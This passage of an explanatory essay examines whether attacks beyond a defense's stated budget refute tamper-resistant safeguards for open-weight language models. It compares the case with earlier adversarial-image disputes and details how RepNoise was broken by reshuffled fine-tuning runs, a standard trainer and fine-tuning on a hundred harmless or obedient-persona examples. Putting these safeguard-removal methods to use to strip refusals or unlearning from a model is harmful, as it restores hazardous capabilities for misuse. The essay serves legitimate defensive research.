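# Whether attacks beyond a defense's stated limits refute it: the dispute over tamper-resistant open-weight models

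## What a stated budget is and what counts as a break

An open-weight model is an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM), whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. A developer who keeps them on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that these measures stop working once the weights are public, and that nobody can recall the copies. The developer can still train some protection, called a safeguard, into the weights before release. Tampering means changing the weights, or the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads (its activations), to weaken the safeguard. Tamper resistance is how well the safeguard survives tampering.

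Researchers have been trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards for several years. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later. The people who propose a method test it against an attacker limited to a certain number of training rounds, a certain amount of data and certain settings. Someone else then breaks it, often by exceeding those limits, and it is not obvious what the break proves. The defenders never promised protection against that attack, but an attacker who has the model's weights has no reason to stay within the limits.

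### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company does this to adapt a model to its own documents, while an attacker might use a few thousand harmful questions paired with helpful answers.

Fine-tuning works the same way in both cases. In each step, the training software takes a handful of examples, called a batch, and measures how badly the model predicts them, which is called the loss. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. Raising it speeds up training but can wreck the model. Many people vary it over the run, increasing it from near zero at the start (a warmup) and letting it decay at the end. A variant called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves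 the original weights alone and trains small added matrices instead.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a good idea of the scale of a serious attack in *Deep Ignorance*, where their own defense is to keep hazardous text out of the training data from the start. They attacked their models with biology text in batches of 16 passages, each up to 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), at a learning rate of 0.00002. One step covers at most 32,768 tokens, so 305 million tokens take under 10,000 steps. They ran the attack twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

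### Two safeguards, and a test for one of them

Most released models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it learns to decline them. The model still retains the knowledge needed to answer. Fine-tuning it for a few steps or deleting selected weights (pruning) is often enough to remove the refusal behavior.

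Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained a model to minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss uses a direction found by comparing the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice at some dangerous topic with its activations when the prompt calls it an expert. It pushes the activations on hazardous text along this direction, toward the novice. The retain loss penalizes any change in the activations on ordinary text, and α sets the weight of that penalty. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this lowered the score on the researchers' test of hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers had in mind mainly models behind a company's interface, and they state that the method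 does not stop anyone from teaching an open model the material again. Much of the later work on tamper resistance tries to prevent this retraining.

Most of the experiments in this dispute use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, but the questions contain no weapon recipes. One is about which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user. They don't assume that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a working plan. To check whether the test was a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, they held back 122 questions too sensitive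 to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test. A model that climbs from 25% to the low forties under attack may therefore have recovered some virology, or it may have learned patterns in how people write exam questions. For this reason, they also use a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

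### Four kinds of limit

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. The stated budget is the part of it that sets limits. In the papers on tamper resistance the limits come in four kinds:

- Quantities of training. O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.
- Ranges of settings. The main results for RepNoise, a defense from 2024, cover three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.00008.
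- Kinds of attack. RepNoise assumes an attacker who only fine-tunes, so pruning is out of scope.
- The attacker's resources. TAR, another defense from 2024, assumes an attacker with limited computing power.

An attack that defeats the safeguard is a within-budget break if it stays within all of these limits and an out-of-budget attack if it exceeds any of them.

It can be unclear whether an attack exceeds a defense's stated limits, because authors don't always declare them. Qi and colleagues note that the learning rates for RepNoise were not part of its explicit threat model. They were only the ones its creators tried, though the creators did warn that high learning rates defeat the defense. It seems fair to count a limit as stated when a defense's creators write that protection ends there. Treating every untested setting as out of bounds seems much less fair, because then only an exact rerun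 of the original experiment could count against a defense.

The limits also depend on one another. TAR's creators ran one attack for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and another for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64, which showed the model twice as many examples. A learning rate five times higher can also change what a given number of steps achieves, so a step limit stated without these settings only loosely limits an attack.

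### Hitting times and guarantees

The clearest formal treatment comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They start from a single, fully specified attack $A$: which weights it trains, with which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), at which learning rates, and how it samples its data. Let $\theta$ be the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of the attack, and $L$ the loss on the attacker's examples. Fix a threshold $\epsilon$ that counts as success. The hitting time is the smallest number of steps at which the expected loss reaches the threshold:

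$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{\, t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

If the loss never reaches the threshold, the hitting time is infinite. Experimenters often use a test score in place of the loss, such as 60% accuracy on hazardous questions. They should also require that the model keep its general abilities, because a model that produces nonsense is of no use to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a successful attack.

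Now take a whole family $F$ of attacks, for instance all fine-tuning runs at any learning rate. Its hitting time is that of the fastest member:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{F}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in F} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

A guarantee, or certificate, is a number $B$, computed from some measurable property of the released weights, for which $B \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{F}(\theta)$ always holds. If the family contains one attack, Rosati and colleagues call the guarantee attack-relative. If it contains more, the guarantee must hold against every one of them, and they call it robust. (A guarantee of one step is worthless, because any attack on a model that isn't already broken needs at least one.)

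The fastest attack in the family sets the guaranteed time, so adding attacks lowers that time if one of them is faster than all the existing ones and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is why it matters that rescaling the weights without changing any output can speed up recovery, as the same paper shows.

Suppose a defense faces three attacks. Its creators tested ordinary fine-tuning for 500 steps, at learning rates up to some maximum, saw no recovery, and claim resistance for 500 steps.

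| Attack | Settings | Steps needed | Steps needed without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the tested ones | 900 | 300 |
| B | a different warmup, learning rate within the tested range | 400 | 100 |
| C | learning rate ten times the tested maximum | 60 | 50 |

As a guarantee against attack A, the claim holds with room to spare. A critic who runs A for 900 steps will break the model, but that attack is out of budget and doesn't refute the claim, which covers only 500 steps. If the creators claimed resistance to fine-tuning within a range of learning rates, however, attack B belongs to the family. The family's hitting time is then 400 steps, so the claim of 500 is false and B is a within-budget break.

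Attack C is outside the budget, yet it takes far less computing than the other two attacks. Exceeding a limit on a quantity, such as the number of steps, does take more computing. But when the limit is on a range of settings or a kind of attack, an attacker can exceed it with no extra computing, for example by raising the learning rate. Knowing that an attack exceeded a stated limit therefore says very little about whether an attacker has the resources to run it.

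The last column of the table gives the cost ratio, which is the hitting time on the defended model divided by the hitting time on the undefended one under the same attack. The ratio is 3 for attack A, 4 for B and 1.2 for C, so the defense barely slows attack C. A reader who saw only the figure of 60 steps couldn't tell whether the defense had failed or the attack was fast on any model.

Experiments can support a guarantee but not prove it, because researchers can test only a finite number of attacks and report the fastest. An untried attack from the same family may be faster. A single attack from that family that succeeds within the stated budget is enough to disprove the guarantee.

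The step count leaves out the compute used for preparation and for repeated attempts. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates that come after any preprocessing of the weights, and say that anyone who wants a guarantee in terms of compute must state the compute used for preprocessing separately. Searching for good settings also takes compute. The definition uses the expected loss over the attack's randomness, but an attacker can run the same attack five times with different random seeds and keep the best result. This takes five times as much compute and may succeed where the average run fails.

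### Three questions that get mixed up

When a critic says a defense is broken, the statement raises three questions that can have different answers, though readers tend to hear it as one claim.

1. Did the attack respect the stated budget?
2. Did the headline claim include that budget?
3. Do real attackers face it?

Qi and colleagues compare the situation to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The standard behind the rating, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also limits TL-15 testers to the door and front face. A separate class, TL-15X6, covers the body as well, and other classes cover torches and explosives. The 15 minutes include only the time when tools are on the safe, so the whole test can last for hours.

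Suppose a burglar cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe in four minutes. The rating is still correct, because its budget doesn't include attacks through the back. If the shop had sold the safe as burglar-proof, the burglar would have proved the shop wrong, because that claim had no stated limits. The rating's name is clearer than most about its budget, since it includes both the tools (TL) and the minutes (15).

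Headline claims about language models vary in how fully they state their limits. The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* gives the 10,000 steps and the 300 million tokens, which is more than many do, but it omits learning rates, and the full title refers to "tamper-resistant safeguards" without any limit. Qi and colleagues say that authors who claim general durability must test it against the large space of weight changes open to an attacker, and that those who can't do so must describe a narrower threat model and test thoroughly inside it.

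The comparison with a safe fails for real attackers because a defender can't limit how long someone works on a file on their own computer. A jeweler can help keep a burglar within the safe's 15 minutes by installing an alarm and choosing a shop near a police station. Zloczower and colleagues describe a defender who commits to a defense and releases it before the attacker chooses the data, objective, optimizer, schedule and number of updates. They also borrow an observation that Nicholas Carlini and coauthors made about attacks on other machine-learning systems, that few reasonable threat models have an attacker who can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

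Real attackers still run out of money, hardware, patience and skill, and suitable training data may be harder to get than processors. But a paper's limits match a real attacker's only if its authors chose them with one in mind. The 17-hour run on two processors comes to 34 processor-hours, which is within reach of anybody who can rent a server. A defense that held for a thousand times as many processor-hours would be useful against many people, even though its limit would also be unenforceable.

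### Accidents and adversaries

What a defense has to withstand also depends on whether anyone is trying to remove it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates safety problems, where harm is mostly accidental, from security problems, where someone causes it on purpose. Safety engineers can estimate from data how often accidents happen and try to reduce the average harm. Security engineers try to minimize the largest loss an opponent can cause, because adversaries look for the weakest point and attack it every time. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen in every use by an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

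For open-weight models, the average-case problem is accidental removal of safeguards, and the worst-case problem is deliberate removal. Someone might accidentally strip out a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on customer-service transcripts. In the made-up example, suppose 1,000 people fine-tune the defended model for their own reasons, each for fewer than 500 steps. If 999 of them use settings like those of attack A and one happens to use those of attack C, the safeguard survives in 99.9% of cases. That is an excellent result for average-case safety, but the safeguard's hitting time against an attacker who knows about C is still 60.

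Security researchers usually treat a defense as largely discredited once one adaptive attack (an attack designed with the defense in mind) gets past it. That is right by the worst-case standard but not by the average-case standard, because a safeguard that an expert can bypass may still prevent many accidents. RepNoise and TAR were meant to solve the worst-case problem, so it is fair to judge them by the worst-case standard.

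The two cases can overlap, though. O'Brien and colleagues imitated a legitimate user by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with the same settings as in their biology attack. They point out that this also works as an attack, and one that takes exceptionally few resources because it requires no hazardous data. If harmless text is enough to undo a safeguard, a malicious user can deliberately remove it the same way a legitimate user would by accident, and a budget that limits the attacker's supply of hazardous data gives no protection.

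## An earlier case: image classifiers attacked outside their pixel limits

The same argument arose in 2017 over image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories, such as kinds of road sign or the digits 0 to 9. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and coauthors had made a leading classifier mislabel pictures it had previously labeled correctly, by changing the pixels so slightly that people typically couldn't see the difference. Researchers call an input designed to make a model err an adversarial example.

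The attacker here changes the input, not the weights, so this isn't tampering. But defenders had the same trouble defining how much the attacker may do. Someone who may change a photograph without limit can turn a cat into a dog, and a classifier that then labels it "dog" is correct. Defenders therefore limited the size of the change, and critics soon attacked the classifiers with changes beyond that limit.

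### A limit on every pixel

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with a brightness between 0 and 1. The attacker could change all of them, but each by at most 0.3. If δ is the list of 784 changes, the limit applies to the largest one, which mathematicians call the L∞ norm:

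$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le 0.3$$

They then trained the classifier to do well on the worst image within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ to image x that raises the loss most, given the true label y. The defender trains the network to make that loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network like this, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit and takes 40 steps. Each step moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

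The finished classifier got 98.8% of unaltered test digits right. It still got 89.3% right against the strongest attack its developers tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. They also ran an open contest, the *mnist challenge* (2017), in which anyone could attack a model of this kind under the same limit. After they published the model's weights, the first result listed was 89.62% accuracy. Almost four years later, the best entry had lowered accuracy to 88.00%.

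*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a single conference. Its attacks defeated six completely and one partially while staying within each defense's stated limits, but they didn't invalidate the claims of Mądry and colleagues.

### The same classifier under a different measure

The largest change to any pixel is only one way to measure a change. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. These measures can disagree badly. Suppose one attacker shifts every pixel of a digit by 0.25 and another turns nine black pixels white:

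| Change | Largest change (L∞) | Sum of changes (L1) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.25 | 0.25 | 196 | 7 |
| Nine pixels by 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The 0.3 limit allows the first change, which covers the whole image in visible noise, but forbids the second, which leaves a few specks and is about 22 times smaller when summed over all pixels.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the digit classifier with changes closer to the second kind. They dropped the limit of 0.3 and used a method that keeps a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms small. They built their adversarial examples against three undefended classifiers, with nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, and then tested them on the defended one, so they didn't need its weights. At a medium setting, the attack worked on 94.5% of 1,000 test digits. The changes to a digit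 added up to about 34 on average, but the largest change to any one pixel in a digit averaged 0.97. PGD without the limit of 0.3 fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time, but its changes added up to about 270.

Sharma and Chen concluded that L∞ shouldn't be the only measure of how distorted an image looks, and that the contest's rule constrained attackers unrealistically. Their evidence about how distorted the images look is weaker than their evidence about success rates. The images they presented as barely distorted came from a milder attack setting that fooled the classifier only 39.9% of the time, and they judged the distortion themselves rather than testing it with human subjects.

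The paper has circulated under two titles, one beginning with "Breaking" and the other with "Attacking", and the dispute is largely about which word is right. Even at the gentler setting, the attack was out of budget, with the largest pixel change averaging 0.8, well over twice the limit. Mądry and colleagues could fairly answer that they never promised robustness to such large changes. They had written that they focused on L∞ attacks and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

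The defenders could not easily have set a higher limit, either. When Sharma and Chen tried retraining the classifier with limits of 0.4 and above, it got about 11% of digits right, roughly the same as guessing. Mądry and colleagues also point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform gray.

But Mądry and colleagues had claimed a little more than the limit covers. Their abstract describes a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", and only the body of the paper specifies that the adversary must stay within the limit. They also reported that the digit classifier kept quite good accuracy against changes with an L2 norm as large as 4.5. Sharma and Chen's successful examples at the medium setting had an average L2 norm of 4.19, so many of them must have been inside that range. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network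 model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) later found that this classifier could be fooled by L2 changes as small as those that fool undefended networks. These results contradicted the side claim about L2 but not the main claim.

### A break inside the limit

The defense called adversarial logit pairing failed in a different way. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed it to protect classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category and picks the category with the highest score. During training, the method pairs each picture with an adversarial version of it and penalizes the model when the two sets of scores differ.

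They allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, or about 0.06, and assumed an attacker who has the weights and wants the classifier to output a particular wrong label. Under these conditions, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defenders' released models without changing any pixel by more than 16/255. They began with the defenders' own attack code, which took 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote their own version of the standard attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen for 98.6% of the images.

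Plots of the loss around individual pictures were sometimes bumpier for the defended model than for an ordinary one. The attack needed more steps to cross the bumpier surface, but it still reduced both models to roughly 0% accuracy.

Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps in their ImageNet tests. Their threat model restricts only the size of the change and what the attacker knows, not the number of steps, so Engstrom and colleagues broke the defense within its stated limits. However, Kannan's group told them that the published figures came from other models, which it hadn't released. The 0.6% result therefore refutes the claim for the released models, but outsiders couldn't check the models behind the 27.9%.

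### Does anyone attack this way?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which applies even to a defense that works within its stated limits. They found well over fifty papers that set such limits, but they could not find a compelling example of a real product or system whose attacker would need to make an imperceptible change.

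A common example in these papers is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it's much easier to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under any of these norms.

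They also attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues by altering only background pixels, so that anyone could still read the digit. The classifier failed every time. When they drew a line across the image at random, it took a median of six tries to cause an error. An attacker could also submit unaltered images until the classifier got one wrong, and some defenses make this easier by raising the error rate on such images. The digit classifier got 99.2% of unaltered images right with normal training and 98.8% with the defense, so it made about 50% more errors with the defense.

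Defenders of pixel limits reply that a fixed limit makes progress measurable. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the clear rules helped follow-up research. They explain that Ian Goodfellow and others proposed the problem as an easily scored toy, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both their paper and *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Kannan and colleagues also acknowledged that they chose the L∞ limit because it suited benchmarks, and that they expected realistic attackers to do something else. A common limit made it possible to establish that four years of attacks on the digit classifier had gained less than two percentage points.

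The hope that solutions would carry over has held up less well. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defenses trained directly on the measure they were scored by, and their robustness didn't seem to extend to other attacks. Defenses were also hard to score correctly, and three papers between them showed that 18 were weaker than reported. Even the ranking of defenses can depend on the exact limit. Schott and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 favored the Mądry classifier over their own model, while 0.35 would have favored theirs.

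Gilmer and colleagues seem right that robustness within a pixel limit is weak evidence of security. The tests were still useful, though. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that fails against small L∞ changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. An attacker with fewer restrictions can still make those small changes.

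### Rules for attackers and defenders

Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper as a guide to testing defenses, and its nine authors came from several sides of the dispute. Mądry was one of them, as were two of the three researchers who wrote *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and Athalye, who had helped to break that defense.

They ask every defender to state a threat model because, they argue, a claim of robustness without one is often either untestable or trivially false. If the defense is meant for security, the attacker it describes should also resemble a real one, which partly answers Gilmer's complaint.

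Attackers, in turn, have to stay within the threat model. If a defense claims resistance to changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, defeating it with small L∞ changes is important and useful research, but it is "not a break of the defense". A footnote cites Sharma and Chen as an example of an attack explicitly outside the threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey based partly on this guide, states that fair attackers must follow the threat model exactly. The rule protects defenders less when they claim robustness in general. Carlini and colleagues advise them to test against other kinds of change as well, such as rotations and random noise.

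They are much less tolerant of limits on the attacker's effort. A threat model may restrict how the attacker changes the image, but not how the attacker searches for that change, and defenders should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary. Their remark about 100 and 1,000 iterations comes from this discussion. They recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then doubling the iterations to check that success doesn't rise further. Attacks on ordinary photographs with full access to the model generally level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though some have needed a million. Adversarial logit pairing failed a version of this check when Engstrom and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 100. Zloczower and colleagues have since applied the check to fine-tuning attacks on language models.

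It isn't obvious how these rules apply to a limit on fine-tuning steps. Each step moves the weights, so a limit on steps partly restricts the size of the change, as the limit of 0.3 does. But it also restricts how long the attacker can work, which the guide doesn't allow. Carlini and colleagues didn't have to settle this, because they exclude attacks on the weights from the scope of the defenses they discuss.

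### Where the comparison fails

Entrants in the digit contest submitted their altered images, and a script checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3. The operator of a classifier in everyday use usually can't run this check, because they have no original to compare an image with. But they do receive every image, and can block someone who keeps sending suspicious ones.

Pixel limits also have a natural ceiling, because a large enough change can turn any image gray, and a gray image has no correct label. Fine-tuning has no such ceiling. Further training may damage a model's general abilities, but an attacker can watch for this and go back to an earlier copy.

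A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can enforce a 500-step limit by stopping the training there. Zloczower and colleagues note that some of the defenses they survey were originally meant for such services, where the provider also controls the later training. Once the weights are public, the developer can't enforce the limit or even find out that someone has exceeded it.

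## RepNoise: a defense tested within a narrow range of learning rates

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, a defense for models whose weights are public, in *Representation Noising*. They applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open chat model from Meta that refuses most harmful requests, and then tried to train the refusals away.

### Pushing harmful text toward noise

Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful text, so RepNoise is designed to damage that ability by scrambling the activations that such text produces inside the model.

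The training data consists of 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on the safe answers, and it keeps the model usable. The ascent term is the loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The noise term measures how far each layer's activations on harmful answers are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training shrinks that distance. If the distance reached zero, the activations would contain no information about the text, so the later layers could not use them to build an answer.

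The defense seems to depend heavily on its noise term. When Rosati and his coauthors left it out, an attack with 10,000 examples made the model about as harmful as an undefended one. The early layers matter too, since freezing the first ten during defense training removed all protection.

The side effects looked small on standard tests, with the score on a general-knowledge exam falling from 46% to 45%. But the defended model fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88% before the defense.

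### The budget they described and the budget they tested

Rosati and several of the same coauthors had already set out what such a defense should achieve in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They assume that the attacker's training budget is too small to train a model from scratch, and that the defender picks a threshold for acceptable harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no amount of fine-tuning takes it past the threshold, and weak resistance if getting past it takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

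They also advised researchers to test learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it, with as many examples and passes through the data as possible. In a small trial of a simpler defense, they had found that attacks worked at learning rates above 8 × 10⁻⁵. They noted that a real attacker would probably experiment with the rate.

The main tests of RepNoise were much narrower than this. The attack made one pass through 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, at one of three learning rates. The model then answered 300 harmful questions, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The harmfulness score is the average of these estimates. It runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.05 for the undefended model before any attack.

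| Learning rate | Examples | Undefended, after attack | RepNoise, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

These results are impressive, and no other method tested did nearly as well across all six settings. It is harder to tell from them how well the defense would work in other settings.

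The formal threat model has few limits. The attacker has the weights and trains them on harmful examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the defender can't intervene. The abstract adds a serious restriction, that the attacker's examples must come from the same distribution as the defender's. An attack with 100 examples from BeaverTails left the score at 0.06, but the same attack with 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions, raised it to 0.74. The RepNoise paper reports this failure and a partial remedy. Training the defense on other HEx-PHI examples brought the score back down to 0.01.

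Rosati and colleagues explain in an appendix that they picked the three learning rates, which aren't in the threat model, "arbitrarily", for convenience. They had seen that rates below 3 × 10⁻⁵ didn't make the models harmful and that much higher ones often garbled the output. They also tried eight other rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and RepNoise's score never rose above 0.16. (At 4 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ the attacked model's output was disfluent, so the attack failed there by breaking the model.)

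Another appendix describes attacks that worked. With 10,000 examples at 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the highest rate in the main tests, the score reached 0.74. Two passes through the same examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ also worked. The defense was sensitive to the random seed too. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, the model from one seed withstood three passes, but the model from another failed after one. The defenders themselves found this last failure, which is inside the main tested range. They warn in a footnote to the main text that a thorough search for settings can still defeat RepNoise, and that it isn't yet a comprehensive defense.

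The rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ therefore counts as a stated limit. The defenders wrote that RepNoise defends against "all attacks with lower learning rates" than this, so their claim extends beyond the three main rates to the whole range below the limit. They had tested ten rates in that range.

The paper's headline claim was even broader. The abstract mentions the distribution limit and says that RepNoise remains ineffective in some areas, but it gives no learning rates or numbers of examples. Qi and colleagues cite the paper under the title *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, which states no limits.

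Real attackers also use methods other than supervised fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reports that a February 2024 search for "uncensored" models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned 267 results. The paper lists examples of models trained to get around safeguards. Some were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one was made by merging two models, but RepNoise's stated limits include neither method.

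### The same attack, run five times

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published tests of RepNoise and TAR to show how easily a test can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They chose these two defenses because the papers introducing them stated clear threat models and reported the defenses' failures. They didn't mean to single them out, and they credit both as early progress.

They took some care to be fair. They attacked the weights the RepNoise team had released, so a poor copy of the defense couldn't explain the results. They checked with the creators that their reproductions were correct, and they thank Rosati for feedback. They also kept mostly to the cases RepNoise was supposed to handle.

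In their first experiment, Qi and his coauthors kept the original code, data, learning rates and scoring, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The original attack code gave the same result on every run because it presented the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word. At learning rates of 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores fell within the spread of the new runs, and the team could reproduce them by turning shuffling off again.

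This attack breaks the defense within its stated limits, none of which covers the order of the examples, and a defender can't control that order. The attacker may need up to five runs instead of one, but each run fit on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The RepNoise team did disclose the sensitivity to random seeds, but their main results came from one seed, so readers couldn't tell from those results how much they might vary.

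In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The original code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long), so part of each update went into learning to predict filler. The new setup computed the loss only on the answers. The attack succeeded more consistently and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The researchers also let the model sample its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely word, so the trainer may not explain the whole difference.

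This test also stayed within the defense's stated limits, since it used the original learning rates, examples and kind of attack. An attacker is more likely to use a popular, well-tested trainer than a researcher's own code. If anything, the original tests measured resistance to a slightly faulty attack.

Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test items appeared in the data used for training and attack, although the RepNoise paper describes the test questions as unseen. To check whether this mattered, they assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from BeaverTails, with no overlap between the two sets. The defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful, so the overlap in the original data doesn't explain why the defense failed.

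### A hundred harmless examples

The third experiment used no harmful data. One version trained the model on 100 examples in which it plays an absolutely obedient agent and answers ordinary requests. The other used 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset, picked by a method for finding harmless examples that weaken safeguards. After 25 passes through either set, the defended model had largely recovered its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Either attack took less than half the computing of one pass through 10,000 BeaverTails examples.

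It's harder to say whether this attack stayed within the budget. The formal threat model defines an attack as training on harmful data, which excludes harmless data. But an appendix to the RepNoise paper claims protection against both obedient-persona and harmless fine-tuning, and the evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, training on ten persona examples raised the score from about 1.0 to 4.2 without the defense and to 3.4 with it. After training on all 52,002 Alpaca examples, the undefended model scored 1.68 and the defended one 2.13, so the defense made the result slightly more harmful.

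It is fairest to say that the threat model did not specify whether it covered this attack. The attack contradicts the claim in the appendix, but not the claim about harmful examples from the same distribution.

The harmless-data attack does more damage to the explanation of why RepNoise works. The abstract attributes the protection to removing information about harmful text. Qi and colleagues argue that if the information were gone, training on text that doesn't contain it couldn't bring it back. The defenders had some evidence for removal. In their tests, a linear classifier was worse at telling from the defended model's activations whether a text was harmful. But a linear classifier finds only information stored in a simple form. The attack suggests that much of the information remained in a form that the classifier missed but a little training could make usable again.

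Other defenses of this kind have since shown the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods, mainly on image generators and classifiers. They varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the model's initialization one at a time. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one. They conclude that existing methods overfit to the attacker they were trained against.

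### A defense's author tests it again

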